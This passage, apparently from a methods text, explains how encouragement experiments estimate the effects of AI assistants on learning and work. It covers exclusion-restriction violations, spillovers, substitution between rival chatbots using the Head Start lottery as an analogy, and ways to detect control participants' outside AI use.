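Nie and colleagues suggest several reasons an announcement might discourage people. Nearly half the students had enrolled hoping to become programmers, and an email about GPT-4 might make that career look less secure. Students might distrust AI in a course that advertises human teachers, or feel discouraged that a machine can code so easily. The drop was largest among students aged 23 to 40 and those with some coding experience, which fits the worry about jobs, but the researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the overall result. They also considered whether students had left to learn from ChatGPT directly.

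Only students who clicked on the tool saw the course's page about the benefits and risks of GPT-4, so the page can't have deterred the many who never clicked. Students who saw a more cautionary version of the page were no less engaged than those who saw a more positive one.

### Exam scores when the offer changes who sits the exam

Nie and colleagues do estimate an effect of use on exam scores, finding that GPT-4 raised its users' scores by 6.9 points out of 100 (90% interval 0.3 to 14.1). The estimate isn't significant after they correct for the 15 tests they ran. It includes predicted scores for students who skipped the exam, and leaving those students out reduces it to 4.5 points (90% interval −0.3 to 9.7).

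They defend the exclusion restriction by arguing that the offer should hardly affect the score of someone who doesn't use the chat. As a check, they compared students who had ignored the offer with controls, among those who sat the exam. The students who ignored the offer scored 0.54 points higher (standard error 0.81). With predicted scores included, the difference was 0.43 points (90% interval −0.2 to 1.05).

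These small differences become large when we divide them by the first stage. A direct effect of 0.43 points on everyone would account for 3.0 of the 6.9 points, and a direct effect of 1.05 points would account for more than all 6.9. The check also compares different kinds of people, because students who ignored the offer are all never-takers, whereas the controls include people who would have used GPT-4 if they had been given access.

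Almost half of the observed gain in scores came from students who never used the chat. The average exam score was 0.91 points higher in the offered group. Users, who made up a fifth of that group's exam takers, contributed about 0.48 points, and non-users contributed the other 0.43. If the exclusion restriction holds, the non-users' part reflects a difference in ability, and users who sat the exam would have averaged only 84 without GPT-4, compared with 86.6 for non-users. That is possible if struggling students sought help, but users had attended slightly more classes than non-users and done slightly better on the coding exercise in their applications.

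A simpler explanation is that the offer changed who sat the exam. Suppose it had no effect on learning but kept away 4.3% of students, or about 9% of those who would otherwise have sat it. If those students would have averaged 77, their absence would raise the average from 86.1 to 87.0, which would account for the whole difference. A score of 77 is about half a standard deviation below the control average, and weaker students were plausibly the ones who gave up.

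Predicted scores are meant to correct for this, but they work only if students with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to sit the exam, however well they would have done. The recorded characteristics here are poor predictors of performance. The best model's mean squared error was 0.0355, while the variance of the scores was about 0.037, so the model explained only about 4% of the variation and would predict a nearly average score for almost any absent student. Giving absent students a zero reverses the result, with an average of 38.4 in the offered group and 41.7 in the control group. Nie and colleagues rightly reject that as a measure of learning, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing scores.

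### Emails that change how people use an assistant

At Stanford, the suspected direct effect was on people who didn't use the assistant. Encouragement can also affect people who would have used it anyway, by changing how they use it. In a second experiment, Gallegos aimed to change how his econometrics students in Chile used it, randomising them again before their final exam in late 2025.

Roughly half of them received three emails with prompts to paste into GPT-UAI. One told the assistant to act as a tutor, hold back the final answer and guide the student step by step. Another asked it for practice questions and corrections, and the last told it to check its own solutions for errors. The table gives results for the 289 students in the analysis, with standard errors in brackets.

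| Outcome | Without the emails | Change with the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the guidance | 35% | +58 points (4.6) |
| Had used GPT-UAI at least once | 49% | +11 points (5.9) |
| Described their use as tutor-like | 62% | +10 points (5.5) |
| Passed the exam | 65% | +13 points (4.9) |
| Final exam grade, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.22 (0.10) |

If the emails raised grades only by attracting new users, each new user would have gained an average of 2.0 standard deviations (0.218 / 0.109), enough to lift an average student above about 98% of the class. The emails therefore probably helped other students too, most obviously those who would have used GPT-UAI anyway and now used it better. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, scores rose by 5 points on questions that required written reasoning and hardly changed on multiple choice, which fits the emphasis on working step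 by step. However, new users could still account for the whole effect if it was much smaller than estimated. The 95% interval for the effect on grades starts at 0.02 standard deviations, which would require an average gain of only 0.2 per new user.

Whether this violates the exclusion restriction depends on what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is using GPT-UAI at least once, better use by existing users is a direct effect of the emails. Gallegos defines the treatment as seeing the guidance, and estimates that seeing it raised grades by 0.39 standard deviations among students who saw it because of the emails. He describes this as the effect of the whole guidance package. The exclusion restriction is much easier to accept for that treatment, but the estimate doesn't measure the effect of using an assistant.

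It is also unclear how much of the gain came from tutor-like use. The share of students reporting such use rose by only 10 percentage points, so if this increase explained the whole gain, each student who switched would have gained about 2 standard deviations. The survey answers are also unreliable, since 62% of control students described their use of GPT-UAI as tutor-like although only 49% said they had used it.

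The emails could have helped even students who never opened an assistant. Gallegos argues that the emails introduced no new course content. But the prompts in them listed topics, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and models for yes-or-no outcomes, and the course coordinators sent the emails in the two days before the exam. A student might take the list as a hint about the exam and revise those topics from the textbook.

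### Effects that pass between participants

Encouragement can also reach people through their classmates. In Gallegos's second experiment, 17% of the control group said someone had shared the advice with them, and another 17% said they had received the emails themselves. Of the students assigned to get the emails, 19% reported passing the advice on.

Let s1 be the average effect of other people's encouragement on the encouraged group, and s0 its average effect on the controls. The difference s1 − s0 adds to the ITT, so it shifts the estimated effect of use by (s1 − s0) / p, just as a direct effect does. Suppose an email raises use by 20 percentage points and users gain 5 points each, for an ITT of 1 point. If classmates' notes add 0.3 points to the control average and 0.1 to the encouraged group's, the ITT falls to 0.8 and the estimate to 4. Competition, such as grading on a curve, makes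 the estimate too high instead, because one student's gain lowers other students' grades.

If notes help both groups equally, the estimate doesn't change, but the experiment doesn't measure a benefit that everyone received. A university that used the result to predict the effect of emailing the whole class would then underestimate it.

Gallegos counts students who heard the advice from a classmate as having seen it, so his first stage reflects the sharing of advice, but not cases where a student learns the material from the prompts and then explains it to a friend. He presents his results as the effects of sending the emails to part of a class in which advice can spread. The effects might differ if everyone or almost no one received the emails.

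Researchers can assign whole classes to the same group. They can also measure spillovers by emailing, say, 20% of students in some classes and 80% in others, then comparing the controls across classes. Both approaches need many classes, and Gallegos had only seven. Spillovers were probably smaller at Stanford, where at least three-quarters of the students scored zero on the course's measure of how many other participants they knew.

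### Sending the control group a message too

If the control group receives an email from the same sender at the same time, the effects of the reminder and the attention cancel out when the groups are compared. The control emails in the Chilean study could have listed the same exam topics and recommended practising them on paper. A difference in grades would then be harder to attribute to a hint about the exam.

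However, the matching message changes what the experiment compares. If practising on paper also raises grades, the experiment estimates how much better the assistant is than paper practice. A message to controls also wouldn't remove the benefit existing users get from learning to use the assistant better, because that benefit depends on content that only the encouraged group should receive.

A message about AI is particularly hard to match. At Stanford, an email to controls about a new tool for improving coding style would have balanced the interruption, but not any worry about programming jobs. A third group could have received an email describing GPT-4's abilities without an offer of the chat. If their participation had also fallen by about 4 points, the news about AI would be the likely cause. That email might still lead students to use a public chatbot, and adding a third group would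 leave fewer students in each of the others.

### Checking people whose use cannot change

Researchers can look for a direct effect of the encouragement in a group whose use it can't alter. If the encouragement works only through use, it should have no effect on that group's outcomes. *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) uses any effect found in such a group to correct the main estimate.

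They illustrate this with American research on Catholic high schools that used being Catholic as the instrument for attending one. Hardly any pupils who were in public school in eighth grade went on to a Catholic high school, whatever their religion. Yet the Catholic pupils in that group still had better outcomes, so religion must have been related to outcomes in some way other than through attending a Catholic high school. Before correcting for this, attending a Catholic high school appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 25 percentage points and of going to college by 41. After the correction, the estimates were 1 and 6 points, and neither was statistically significant.

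The correction assumes the direct effect is the same in the special group as in everyone else. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider this assumption most credible when circumstances rather than choices prevent the instrument from working. In related research on prostate cancer, they used genetic variants as instruments and women as the comparison group. Such clear-cut groups are harder to find in studies of AI assistants. People who vow never to use AI may resent an email about it more than others do, and employees whose computers can't run the assistant may resent an offer they can't accept.

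Small errors in the direct effect also become large errors in the estimate. In another of their examples, on Dutch mothers, the instrument is having two boys first, which raises the average number of children by 0.065. Their correction changed the estimated effect of another child on employment from −2.9 to −4.9 percentage points. The direct effect they corrected for was only about 0.13 of a percentage point and wasn't statistically significant.

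As with any screening, researchers must choose the group before the encouragement, which Nie and colleagues didn't do. Ni and colleagues' check among customer service agents who never sent a suggestion may have the same weakness. When researchers can predict well who will ignore an offer, they can use that prediction instead, but at Stanford the prediction was very poor. Students who attended more classes, were older, were male or lived in a poorer country were more likely to use GPT-4, but the prediction model's pseudo-R², a measure of predictive power from 0 to 1, was only 0.014.

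### Sensitivity ranges

When no such group exists, researchers can report how their results would change if the direct effect, g, were not zero. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) sets out several ways to do this. In the simplest, the researcher chooses a range for g, subtracts each value from the ITT, recalculates the interval for the effect of use, and reports a range that covers all the intervals.

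If the Stanford offer could have changed exam scores directly by up to half a point in either direction, the 90% interval for the effect of using GPT-4 widens by about 3.5 points on each side (0.5 divided by 0.142), from [0.3, 14.1] to [−3.2, 17.7]. A direct effect of only 0.04 of a point on a 100-point exam would be enough to bring zero into the interval, and a direct effect of about 1 point, or 0.05 standard deviations, would explain the entire estimate. In the Middlebury laboratory, where about two-thirds of the students with permission used ChatGPT, a direct effect would have to be 0.285 standard deviations to explain the entire same-day gain.

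Conley and colleagues also let researchers describe the direct effect g with a probability distribution. If the distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, researchers subtract m / p from the estimate and increase its standard error to √(SE² + (s / p)²). The paper's three examples concern retirement saving, demand for margarine and the returns to schooling. In two of them, the conclusions remained informative after the exclusion restriction was substantially relaxed.

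The method doesn't determine the range, so researchers have to choose it, and those who want their result to hold have a reason to pick a narrow one. They could reduce the temptation by registering the range before they see the data. If they also report how large a direct effect would overturn the result, readers can judge for themselves whether an effect of that size is plausible.

Researchers may also want to allow for defiers. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) gives the narrowest ranges that fit the data when one of the two assumptions fails by a stated amount. A direct effect makes only the numerator uncertain, because the share of compliers still equals the first stage. With defiers, the share of compliers is the first stage plus the share of defiers, so the denominator becomes uncertain too.

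### Bounds without a chosen range

Sometimes the limits of the outcome narrow the possibilities without a guess about g. At Stanford, the share of GPT-4 users who would have sat the exam without it must be between 0% and 100%, so the earlier formula implies that the offer changed non-users' participation by between −15 and +1 points. If no more than 75% of users would have sat the exam without GPT-4, the offer lowered non-users' participation by at least 3 points. These figures ignore sampling error, but they make a direct effect much more plausible than no direct effect.

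A similar method can deal with the missing exam scores if the offer led some students to skip the exam but led none to sit it. About 91% of the controls who sat the exam would then have sat it with the offer too, but nobody knows which ones. If the highest scorers dropped out, the rest would have averaged about 84.8, and the offer raised scores by 2.2 points. If the lowest scorers dropped out, and we assume they would have averaged 40, the rest would have averaged 90.6, and the offer lowered scores by 3.6 points. The data therefore don't establish whether the offer raised or lowered scores among students who would have sat the exam either way.

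Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2018), in *Bounds on Average Treatment Effects with an Invalid Instrument*, narrow such ranges by assuming that some types do at least as well on average as others. They divide the instrument's effect into a part that works through the treatment and a part that doesn't, and apply the method to the Oregon Medicaid lottery. Winning might affect people in ways other than through insurance, for instance by leading them to apply for other benefits.

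For several outcomes, the standard estimate for compliers fell outside the bounds, so either the exclusion restriction or the assumed order must be wrong. If the exclusion restriction is wrong, the standard estimates are too high, though Chen and colleagues judge the error too small to change the original study's overall findings. They also found that imposing the exclusion restriction makes the bounds considerably narrower, which means that much of the precision in studies that impose it comes from an assumption researchers can't confirm.

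### Relaxing the assumption for one type at a time

Hirano and colleagues asked separately whether a flu-vaccine reminder to the physician could affect never-takers and whether it could affect always-takers.

They thought a direct effect on never-takers was unlikely. If neither the patient nor the physician thought the risk of flu high enough for a shot, the reminder probably led to no other care. Always-takers tended to be older and were more likely to have lung disease, so a reminder might prompt the physician to give the shot earlier, advise the patient to avoid crowds or prescribe something else. The table shows the estimated change in hospital admissions, in percentage points, under each combination of assumptions. The figures in brackets are posterior standard deviations, which measure uncertainty much as standard errors do.

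| Who the reminder may affect directly | Compliers | Always-takers | Never-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | −8.2 (6.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Always-takers only | −3.7 (7.8) | −5.3 (3.2) | 0 |
| Never-takers only | −19.6 (14.7) | 0 | +2.2 (2.6) |
| Both groups | −16.8 (16.1) | −5.8 (3.3) | +2.5 (2.7) |

The top row is the standard analysis, in which the vaccine seems to cut compliers' admissions from 12.1% to 3.9%. Hirano and colleagues prefer the row that allows an effect on always-takers only, meaning patients who would have had the shot anyway. In that row, the estimated benefit to compliers is less than half as large, and always-takers appear to benefit from the reminder at least as much as compliers do. Always-takers make up 19% of patients and compliers about 12%, so roughly 70% of the overall reduction comes from people whose vaccination status the reminder didn't change.

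These estimates are less secure than the standard one because they depend on the statistical model. Without the exclusion restriction, always-takers' average outcome when their physicians get a reminder can't be calculated from the data alone, because those patients can't be told apart from vaccinated compliers. Hirano and colleagues had to specify how admissions vary with age and lung disease, and to use a weak prior equivalent to 30 extra patients. They also lacked records of which patients shared a physician, which may have made the results look more precise than they are. The 5.3-point reduction among always-takers is only 1.7 standard deviations from zero.

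The analysis therefore shows that other care could explain much of the reduction in admissions, but not that the vaccine failed to help compliers. An experiment with AI assistants could use the same approach, but the group most at risk of a direct effect depends on the encouragement. An email with tips on prompting is most likely to affect always-takers directly, as in Chile, while an announcement that AI can now write code may affect never-takers more.

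## Control participants who use other chatbots

In Gallegos's second experiment, 95% of the students who got no emails were already studying with a general chatbot. The emails raised use of GPT-UAI by 11 percentage points, and at most 5 of those points could therefore have come from students with no AI. The other new users already had a chatbot, so GPT-UAI could help them only by being better than the one they had.

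### Three different comparisons

Researchers who ask how much an assistant helps may have any of three comparisons in mind.

| The assistant compared with | Someone who needs to know |
|---|---|
| No AI at all | A teacher deciding whether to allow AI in coursework |
| A rival assistant | A university choosing between two suppliers |
| Whatever people would otherwise use | A university deciding whether to offer an assistant to students who can already use others |

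An encouragement design normally estimates an assistant's effect relative to whatever participants would otherwise use. Control participants may use a rival assistant or no AI, so the control group's outcomes reflect a mixture of the two. If most controls use a rival that works equally well, the estimated effect will be close to zero even when both assistants help a great deal.

Economists call this substitution bias, a term from a 2000 paper by James Heckman and colleagues on social experiments. The estimate is biased only if the researcher wanted the first comparison, and it is correct for the third.

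Study abstracts often don't make clear what the AI was compared with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template sentence for reporting results, with a slot for this comparison. It also lists unsanctioned AI use by the control group as a threat to a trial's conclusions.

### Preschools that compete with Head Start

The clearest analysis of the problem comes from research on preschools. Head Start is a free American programme for children from poor families. In fall 2002, a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants were offered a place. The official evaluation found small gains in test scores that soon faded, and many commentators concluded that the programme didn't work.

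Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, reanalysed the data for 3,571 of the children and found that many who lost the lottery had gone to other preschools, which often had public funding and offered similar services.

| Where children went in the first year | Offered a place | Not offered a place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 82.2% | 13.6% | +68.6 points |
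| Another preschool | 8.3% | 31.5% | −23.2 points |
| No preschool | 9.5% | 55.0% | −45.5 points |

The offer raised attendance at Head Start by 68.6 percentage points, and 23.2 of those points came from other preschools. About 34% of compliers would therefore have gone to another preschool without the offer. Attending Head Start raised compliers' test scores by 0.247 standard deviations in the first year, but this is an average over children who would have stayed at home and children who would have gone to another preschool.

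### Splitting the complier effect in two

The same reasoning applies to an assistant A. Suppose encouragement moves a share r of people from a rival to A, and a share n from no AI to A. Let E_R be A's average effect on the first group compared with the rival they gave up, and E_N its average effect on the second group compared with no AI.

If encouragement changes nobody else's choice and has no direct effect, everyone else's outcomes cancel as before, which leaves:

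ITT = r·E_R + n·E_N
first stage for A = r + n
complier effect = (r·E_R + n·E_N) / (r + n) = S·E_R + (1 − S)·E_N

S is r / (r + n), the share of compliers who come from a rival. The complier effect is therefore a weighted average of A's effect compared with a rival and its effect compared with no AI. Researchers can calculate S by dividing the fall in the share of people who use only a rival by the rise in the share who use A. For Head Start, S is 23.2 / 68.6, or 0.34.

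The two effects apply to different people. E_N is the effect of A compared with no AI for people who would otherwise use none. The experiment doesn't show how people who switched to A from a rival would have fared without any AI. They may be keener or more skilled users, and might have lost more by going without it.

The derivation assumes that encouragement changes people's choices only by getting them to start using A, so nobody moves between the rival and no AI. Kline and Walters think this assumption is safe for Head Start because the offer of a place makes Head Start more attractive without changing the alternatives. A free licence for one assistant works in much the same way, but an email that praises AI in general may also lead people who use no AI to start using the rival.

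The decomposition also puts each person in one category. A child attends one preschool at a time, but people often use several chatbots. If someone starts using A and keeps using ChatGPT, the estimate includes the effect of adding a second assistant, which may differ from the effect of replacing the first.

### Counting any AI as the treatment

Suppose a university encourages a random half of its students to use assistant A, and then surveys everyone.

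| What students use | Encouraged | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40% | 10% | +30 points |
| Only a rival | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| Neither | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

Two-thirds of the compliers would have used a rival chatbot without the encouragement. Suppose A and the rival each raise grades by 0.30 standard deviations compared with no AI. The 20% of participants who switch from the rival then gain nothing, and the 10% who switch from no AI gain 0.30, so the ITT is 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.03. Dividing by the first stage of 0.30 gives a complier effect of 0.10, a third of the effect compared with no AI.

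A researcher who wants the effect of using AI compared with using none might define treatment as using any AI, including a rival chatbot. By that definition, 80% of the encouraged students and 70% of the controls are treated. The first stage is 10 percentage points, and the estimate is 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.30, which is correct.

It is correct only because the two assistants are equally good. If A beats the rival by 0.05, the ITT is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.04, and the estimate for any AI rises to 0.40. Students who changed assistants gained a little without changing whether they used AI, so the calculation credits their gain to the 10% who started. This breaks the exclusion restriction in the same way as the light users of Copilot did. In general:

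estimate for any AI = E_N + (r / n)·E_R

In this example r / n is 2, so the error is twice the difference between the two assistants. The effect of A against no AI is 0.30 in every row of the next table.

| A compared with the rival | Complier effect of A | Estimate for any AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 worse | 0 | 0 |
| Equally good | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 better | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 better | 0.20 | 0.60 |

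The first row could describe an employer that persuades staff to switch from a good public chatbot to a weaker approved one. The trial finds no effect, even though the approved assistant helps everyone who had no AI before.

The error grows as AI use spreads, because fewer people are left who are not already using AI. If encouragement moved 28% of students from a rival chatbot and only 2% from no AI, r / n would be 14, and an advantage of 0.05 over the rival would add 0.70 to the estimate.

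Kline and Walters mention a similar problem in a footnote. Some children who lost the lottery got into a Head Start centre outside the experiment, and an offer might move such a child from one centre to another. Kline and Walters counted both as Head Start, so a difference in quality between the centres would have violated the exclusion restriction. They compared the two sets of centres and found them very similar. A researcher who counts any AI as treatment needs the same kind of evidence, for instance that most participants who use a rival chatbot use one with a comparable model.

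### When encouragement promotes the rival too

An email about assistant A may remind some students that they already have ChatGPT on their phones. Suppose the university's email leads the same students to use A as before, and also leads another 5% to start using an equally good rival. Then 40% of the encouraged group use A, 45% use only a rival and 15% use neither.

The ITT rises to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 because 15% of students have gone from no AI to some AI. Dividing this by the first stage for A gives 0.15, but the true complier effect of A is 0.10. The researcher also miscalculates S as one half, because the share of students using only a rival has fallen by a net 15 points. Two-thirds of the students who took up A actually came from a rival.

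Counting use of any AI as treatment gives the right answer here, since 0.045 / 0.15 is 0.30. This approach works even if encouragement leads people to the rival, provided A and the rival are equally good. The decomposition allows them to differ in quality but fails if encouragement leads people to the rival.

A survey of prior AI use, taken before randomisation, can help researchers choose between them. If, among people who previously used no AI, more of the encouraged group than the control group use the rival, the email has probably promoted the rival. If not, the email could still have moved some people to the rival while moving a larger number to A who would otherwise have used the rival.

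### Separating the effect against a rival from the effect against no AI

The experiment gives one complier effect, but the decomposition contains two unknown effects, E_R and E_N. In the university example, where the complier effect is 0.10 and S is two-thirds, any pair that satisfies E_N = 0.30 − 2·E_R fits the result. If the university is confident that E_R, the effect of A compared with the rival, is between −0.05 and 0.05, then E_N, the effect compared with no AI, is between 0.20 and 0.40.

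Comparing groups with different values of S provides more information, but it requires assuming that both effects are the same in each group. The lottery data allow a rough comparison of this kind because Kline and Walters (2016), in slides on the same research, report results separately for children who applied at age three and at age four.

| Age at application | Compliers from other preschools | Complier effect in first year (standard error) |
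|---|---|---|
| Three | 28% | 0.278 (0.041) |
| Four | 41% | 0.213 (0.044) |

The effect is smaller where more children came from other preschools, as we would expect if Head Start does little for those children. Solving the two equations gives an effect of 0.42 compared with no preschool and −0.09 compared with another preschool. The standard errors are about 0.16 and 0.31, so we learn almost nothing from the second estimate. Four-year-olds may also respond differently to preschool, which would invalidate the calculation.

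Kline and Walters use a much fuller version of this idea. They model how families choose between the three options, using differences in how children responded to the offer across sites and characteristics. They conclude that Head Start greatly helps children who would otherwise be at home and has only small effects on those who would otherwise attend another preschool. Other researchers reached similar conclusions by another method. If Head Start has exactly zero effect relative to other preschools, its effect relative to staying at home is 0.247 / 0.66, or about 0.37, which is about 50% larger than the complier effect.

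The value of S can also change within one experiment. Among children who applied at three, the share of compliers drawn from other preschools rose from 28% in the first year to 72% in the second, probably because many state preschools accept only four-year-olds. Chatbots have spread even faster, so a two-year trial of an assistant could begin as a comparison with no AI and end as a comparison with other assistants. The estimated effect could then fall by half even if the assistant worked as well as before.

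### Which comparison a decision needs

Kline and Walters argue that the lottery's complier effect measures the benefit of offering more places at random, even though some of the children would otherwise attend other preschools. This is because the extra children would come from other preschools and from home in the same proportions as the lottery's compliers. Kline and Walters also warn that experiments which artificially cut off the alternatives may not reflect the costs and benefits of real policies.

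Substitution does change the net cost. When a child leaves another subsidised preschool for Head Start, the government saves that subsidy. In Kline and Walters's calculations, Head Start roughly breaks even if these savings are ignored, but its benefits are nearly twice its costs if they are included. The same applies to an employer that pays $30 a month for each new user of an approved assistant. If two-thirds of them give up a $20 monthly chatbot subscription that the employer had been reimbursing, the net cost is about $17 a month per new user.

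The savings depend on the abandoned places staying empty. If other preschools are full, a child who leaves one makes room for another, who benefits, but the government saves nothing. Free chatbots aren't scarce, but an employer with a fixed number of ChatGPT licences might give those that staff stop using to their colleagues. A colleague's gain is then a further benefit of the new assistant, but a comparison of encouraged and unencouraged staff could leave it out or, if the colleague is in the control group, even subtract it from the assistant's estimated effect.

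### Catching AI use in an online experiment

Researchers can estimate the effect of using AI compared with using none by telling control participants not to use it and then checking whether they obey. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, did this with 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied a short report and wrote a reply. A random half could use an assistant built into the page and based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The others had no assistant, and everyone was told not to consult outside sources. Controls had a reason to cheat, because better answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

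The software recorded when participants left the page and saved a copy of their reply every minute. Of the controls, 31% left the page during the task. Cruces and colleagues counted these people as AI users if they also met either of two conditions:

- Their text contained direct signs of AI, such as emojis, bullet points or pieces of a chatbot conversation.
- Their reply grew by more than 75 words between two consecutive copies.

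They chose the 75-word threshold by looking at people who had used the built-in assistant. The median user's largest jump was 198 words, compared with 28 for people who had access but didn't use it. Three-quarters of users had a jump of more than 75 words. The first condition identified 6% of controls and the second identified 12%. Many people met both, so the two conditions together identified 13%.

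The true share is probably higher. A quarter of those who used the built-in assistant fell below the 75-word threshold, so if controls used AI in the same way, the 12% found by the second condition would imply about 16%. Controls who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it out would also be missed, because they would never have left the page. However, controls who drafted the reply in a word processor and pasted it in could be counted as AI users by mistake.

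Control participants' use of other chatbots matters only moderately for the main results. Cruces and colleagues report effects of access of 1.24 standard deviations for participants with less education and 0.83 for those with more. AI use was 70 and 71 percentage points higher with access in these two groups, so the implied complier effects are about 1.8 and 1.2. Assuming that no controls used AI would have given first stages of 81 and 86 points, and complier effects of about 1.5 and 1.0.

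These calculations count the use of any AI as the treatment, which is reasonable when few control participants use it. The built-in assistant already had the report loaded and may have been more convenient than an outside chatbot. But only about 13% of participants would have used AI with or without access to the built-in assistant, compared with about 70% who used it only if they had access. Even if the built-in assistant were better than an outside chatbot by 0.2 standard deviations, the estimate would be off by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

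### Telling people not to use ChatGPT in 2023

Outside use was already a problem when few people had tried a chatbot. In spring 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 people in Britain about ChatGPT, and 82% had never used it. That July, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran an experiment with 1,041 people who had ChatGPT accounts (*No Great Equalizer*, 2023). They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 that they would be excluded from the survey if they used generative AI. After each task, they asked participants which online tools they had used.

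The last two columns give effects on a five-point grading scale. Each effect of use is the effect of encouragement divided by the difference in reported use.

| Task | Encouraged group reporting AI use | Controls reporting AI use | Effect of encouragement | Implied effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving an email | 74% | 8% | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Assessing two arguments | 72% | 6% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
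| Answering questions on a hard text | 69% | 6% | 1.35 | 2.14 |

Haslberger and colleagues instead excluded everyone who disobeyed their instructions, which gave effects of 1.06, 0.60 and 1.99 points. All three are lower than the complier estimates in the table, although they describe them as upper bounds on the effect of use. Excluding these participants removes never-takers from the encouraged group but leaves them in the control group. The two groups then contain different kinds of people, so the difference between their average outcomes is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

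The complier estimates depend on accurate self-reports of AI use. On the email task, the controls who said they had used AI scored about a point lower than the other controls, and Haslberger and colleagues suspect that many of them were inattentive and ticked boxes at random. If none of them had actually used AI, the estimated effect of AI use on the email task would be 1.13 points instead of 1.26.

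Other controls may have hidden their use. To check, Haslberger and colleagues compared controls who denied using AI with encouraged participants who said they hadn't used it and had no reason to lie. The two groups scored about the same. On the hard text, where AI added about two points, hidden use by 10% of controls would have raised their average by 0.2, roughly twice the standard error of the comparison. Widespread hidden use would probably have been visible on that task, but it could easily have gone unnoticed on the assessment task, where AI helped much less. The check also assumes that people who ignored the encouragement were otherwise like the controls, but Haslberger and colleagues thought they were less motivated.

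They also ran samples of answers through Turnitin's AI detector, which estimates what percentage of a document is AI-generated. On the assessment task, the average was 16% for the encouraged group and 0.7% for controls. Since 72% of the encouraged group said they had used AI, the detector clearly missed much of it. If it missed the same proportion among controls, about 3% of them used AI. The detector was useless for the email task, where the averages were 84% and 78%, because ChatGPT had partly written the original email.

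In a pre-test, Haslberger and colleagues also tried a control group that was told nothing about AI. They dropped this group from the main experiment because a substantial share of its members used ChatGPT anyway. Keeping it would have let them compare encouragement with what people ordinarily do. With the control group they kept, the experiment instead compares ChatGPT with no AI, including for people who would normally have used it.

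### Adjusting for people's usual chatbot use

Some researchers allow outside use and adjust for it statistically. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. A random third talked to a version that remembered earlier conversations, another third to one that knew their answers to a long survey, and the rest to one with no personal information. Participants could use any other chatbot in their own time.

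To check whether this mattered, Akbulut and colleagues repeated their analyses while also controlling for how often participants initially said they used chatbots. The results hardly changed. Of 71 coefficients, four moved across a conventional significance threshold, and none of the effects of personalisation crossed the 5% level. The largest change they describe was in willingness to act on the chatbot's advice, where the survey version's initial effect went from −0.39 to −0.34 on a seven-point scale.

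We would expect the results to be stable under this adjustment whether or not outside use mattered. Randomisation had already made habitual use similar across the three groups on average, so controlling for it can only correct chance differences and make the estimates slightly more precise. It doesn't account for what participants did during the five days. If people without a personalised version asked ChatGPT at home, which may remember a great deal about them, both the difference between the groups and the adjusted estimate would shrink.

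Researchers could also ask about habitual use to see whether effects differ between heavy and light users. A smaller effect among heavy users would suggest that outside chatbots were reducing the contrast between the treatment and control groups, although heavy users may also respond differently.

Adjusting for outside use measured during the trial is worse, because encouragement can change that use. Suppose assistant A has no effect on anyone in the earlier university example. Students whom the email moves from a rival to A average 70 with or without the email, and all the students who would not use a rival average 60. If a researcher tries to remove the influence of rivals by dropping everyone who uses only a rival, 60% of the encouraged group and 40% of the controls remain. The remaining encouraged students average 63.3, because a third of them switched from a rival, while the remaining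 controls average 60. A therefore appears to raise grades by 3.3 points even though it has no effect.

Akbulut and colleagues could answer one of the three questions directly because they assigned every participant to a version of a chatbot and compared the versions, rather than inferring the difference from people who happened to switch. Their design can't show what five days of chatbot advice does compared with none. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but there was no group without a chatbot to compare them with.

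### Restricting controls or measuring what they do

Researchers who want to measure the effect of using an AI assistant compared with using no AI have to keep control participants from using any AI, and each way of doing this has a different weakness.

| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking controls to abstain | Short online tasks | Some use AI anyway, and may not admit it |
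| Supervised sessions | Laboratory tasks and exams | The restriction ends when people leave the room |
| Blocking software | Trials lasting several weeks | People can use another device or an unblocked service, and few may agree to take part |
| Logs or surveys without restrictions | Trials lasting months | They don't stop anyone using AI, and can miss some of it |

Supervising participants gives the cleanest comparison between the treatment and control groups. About 1% of the supervised control students at Middlebury admitted using AI, while Cruces and colleagues detected AI use among 13% of control participants online. Blocking can continue after participants go home, and Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 services this way in their trial.

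Restrictions also change who is a complier. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day is an always-taker if the control group is left alone, but a complier if controls are told to abstain and do so. The estimate then depends partly on how habitual users do when they suddenly lose the tool, which may differ from how they would have done if they had never relied on it.

Logs and surveys suit researchers who want to know what an assistant adds to the ones people already have. These researchers should not restrict which chatbots control participants use. They should record both groups' use of A and of rival chatbots, because the decomposition requires both kinds of data. Microsoft's logs didn't cover rivals, so nobody can calculate S for the Copilot trial.

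With enough participants, researchers can answer more than one question by randomising people into three groups. They encourage the first group to use the assistant, leave the second alone, and ask or pay the third to use no AI. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of adding encouragement to people's ordinary habits, and comparing the last two shows the effect of those habits relative to the restriction. Researchers who want to know whether the assistant is better than a particular rival can more simply assign each person to one of them, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their three versions.

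## Paying people to stop or start using AI assistants

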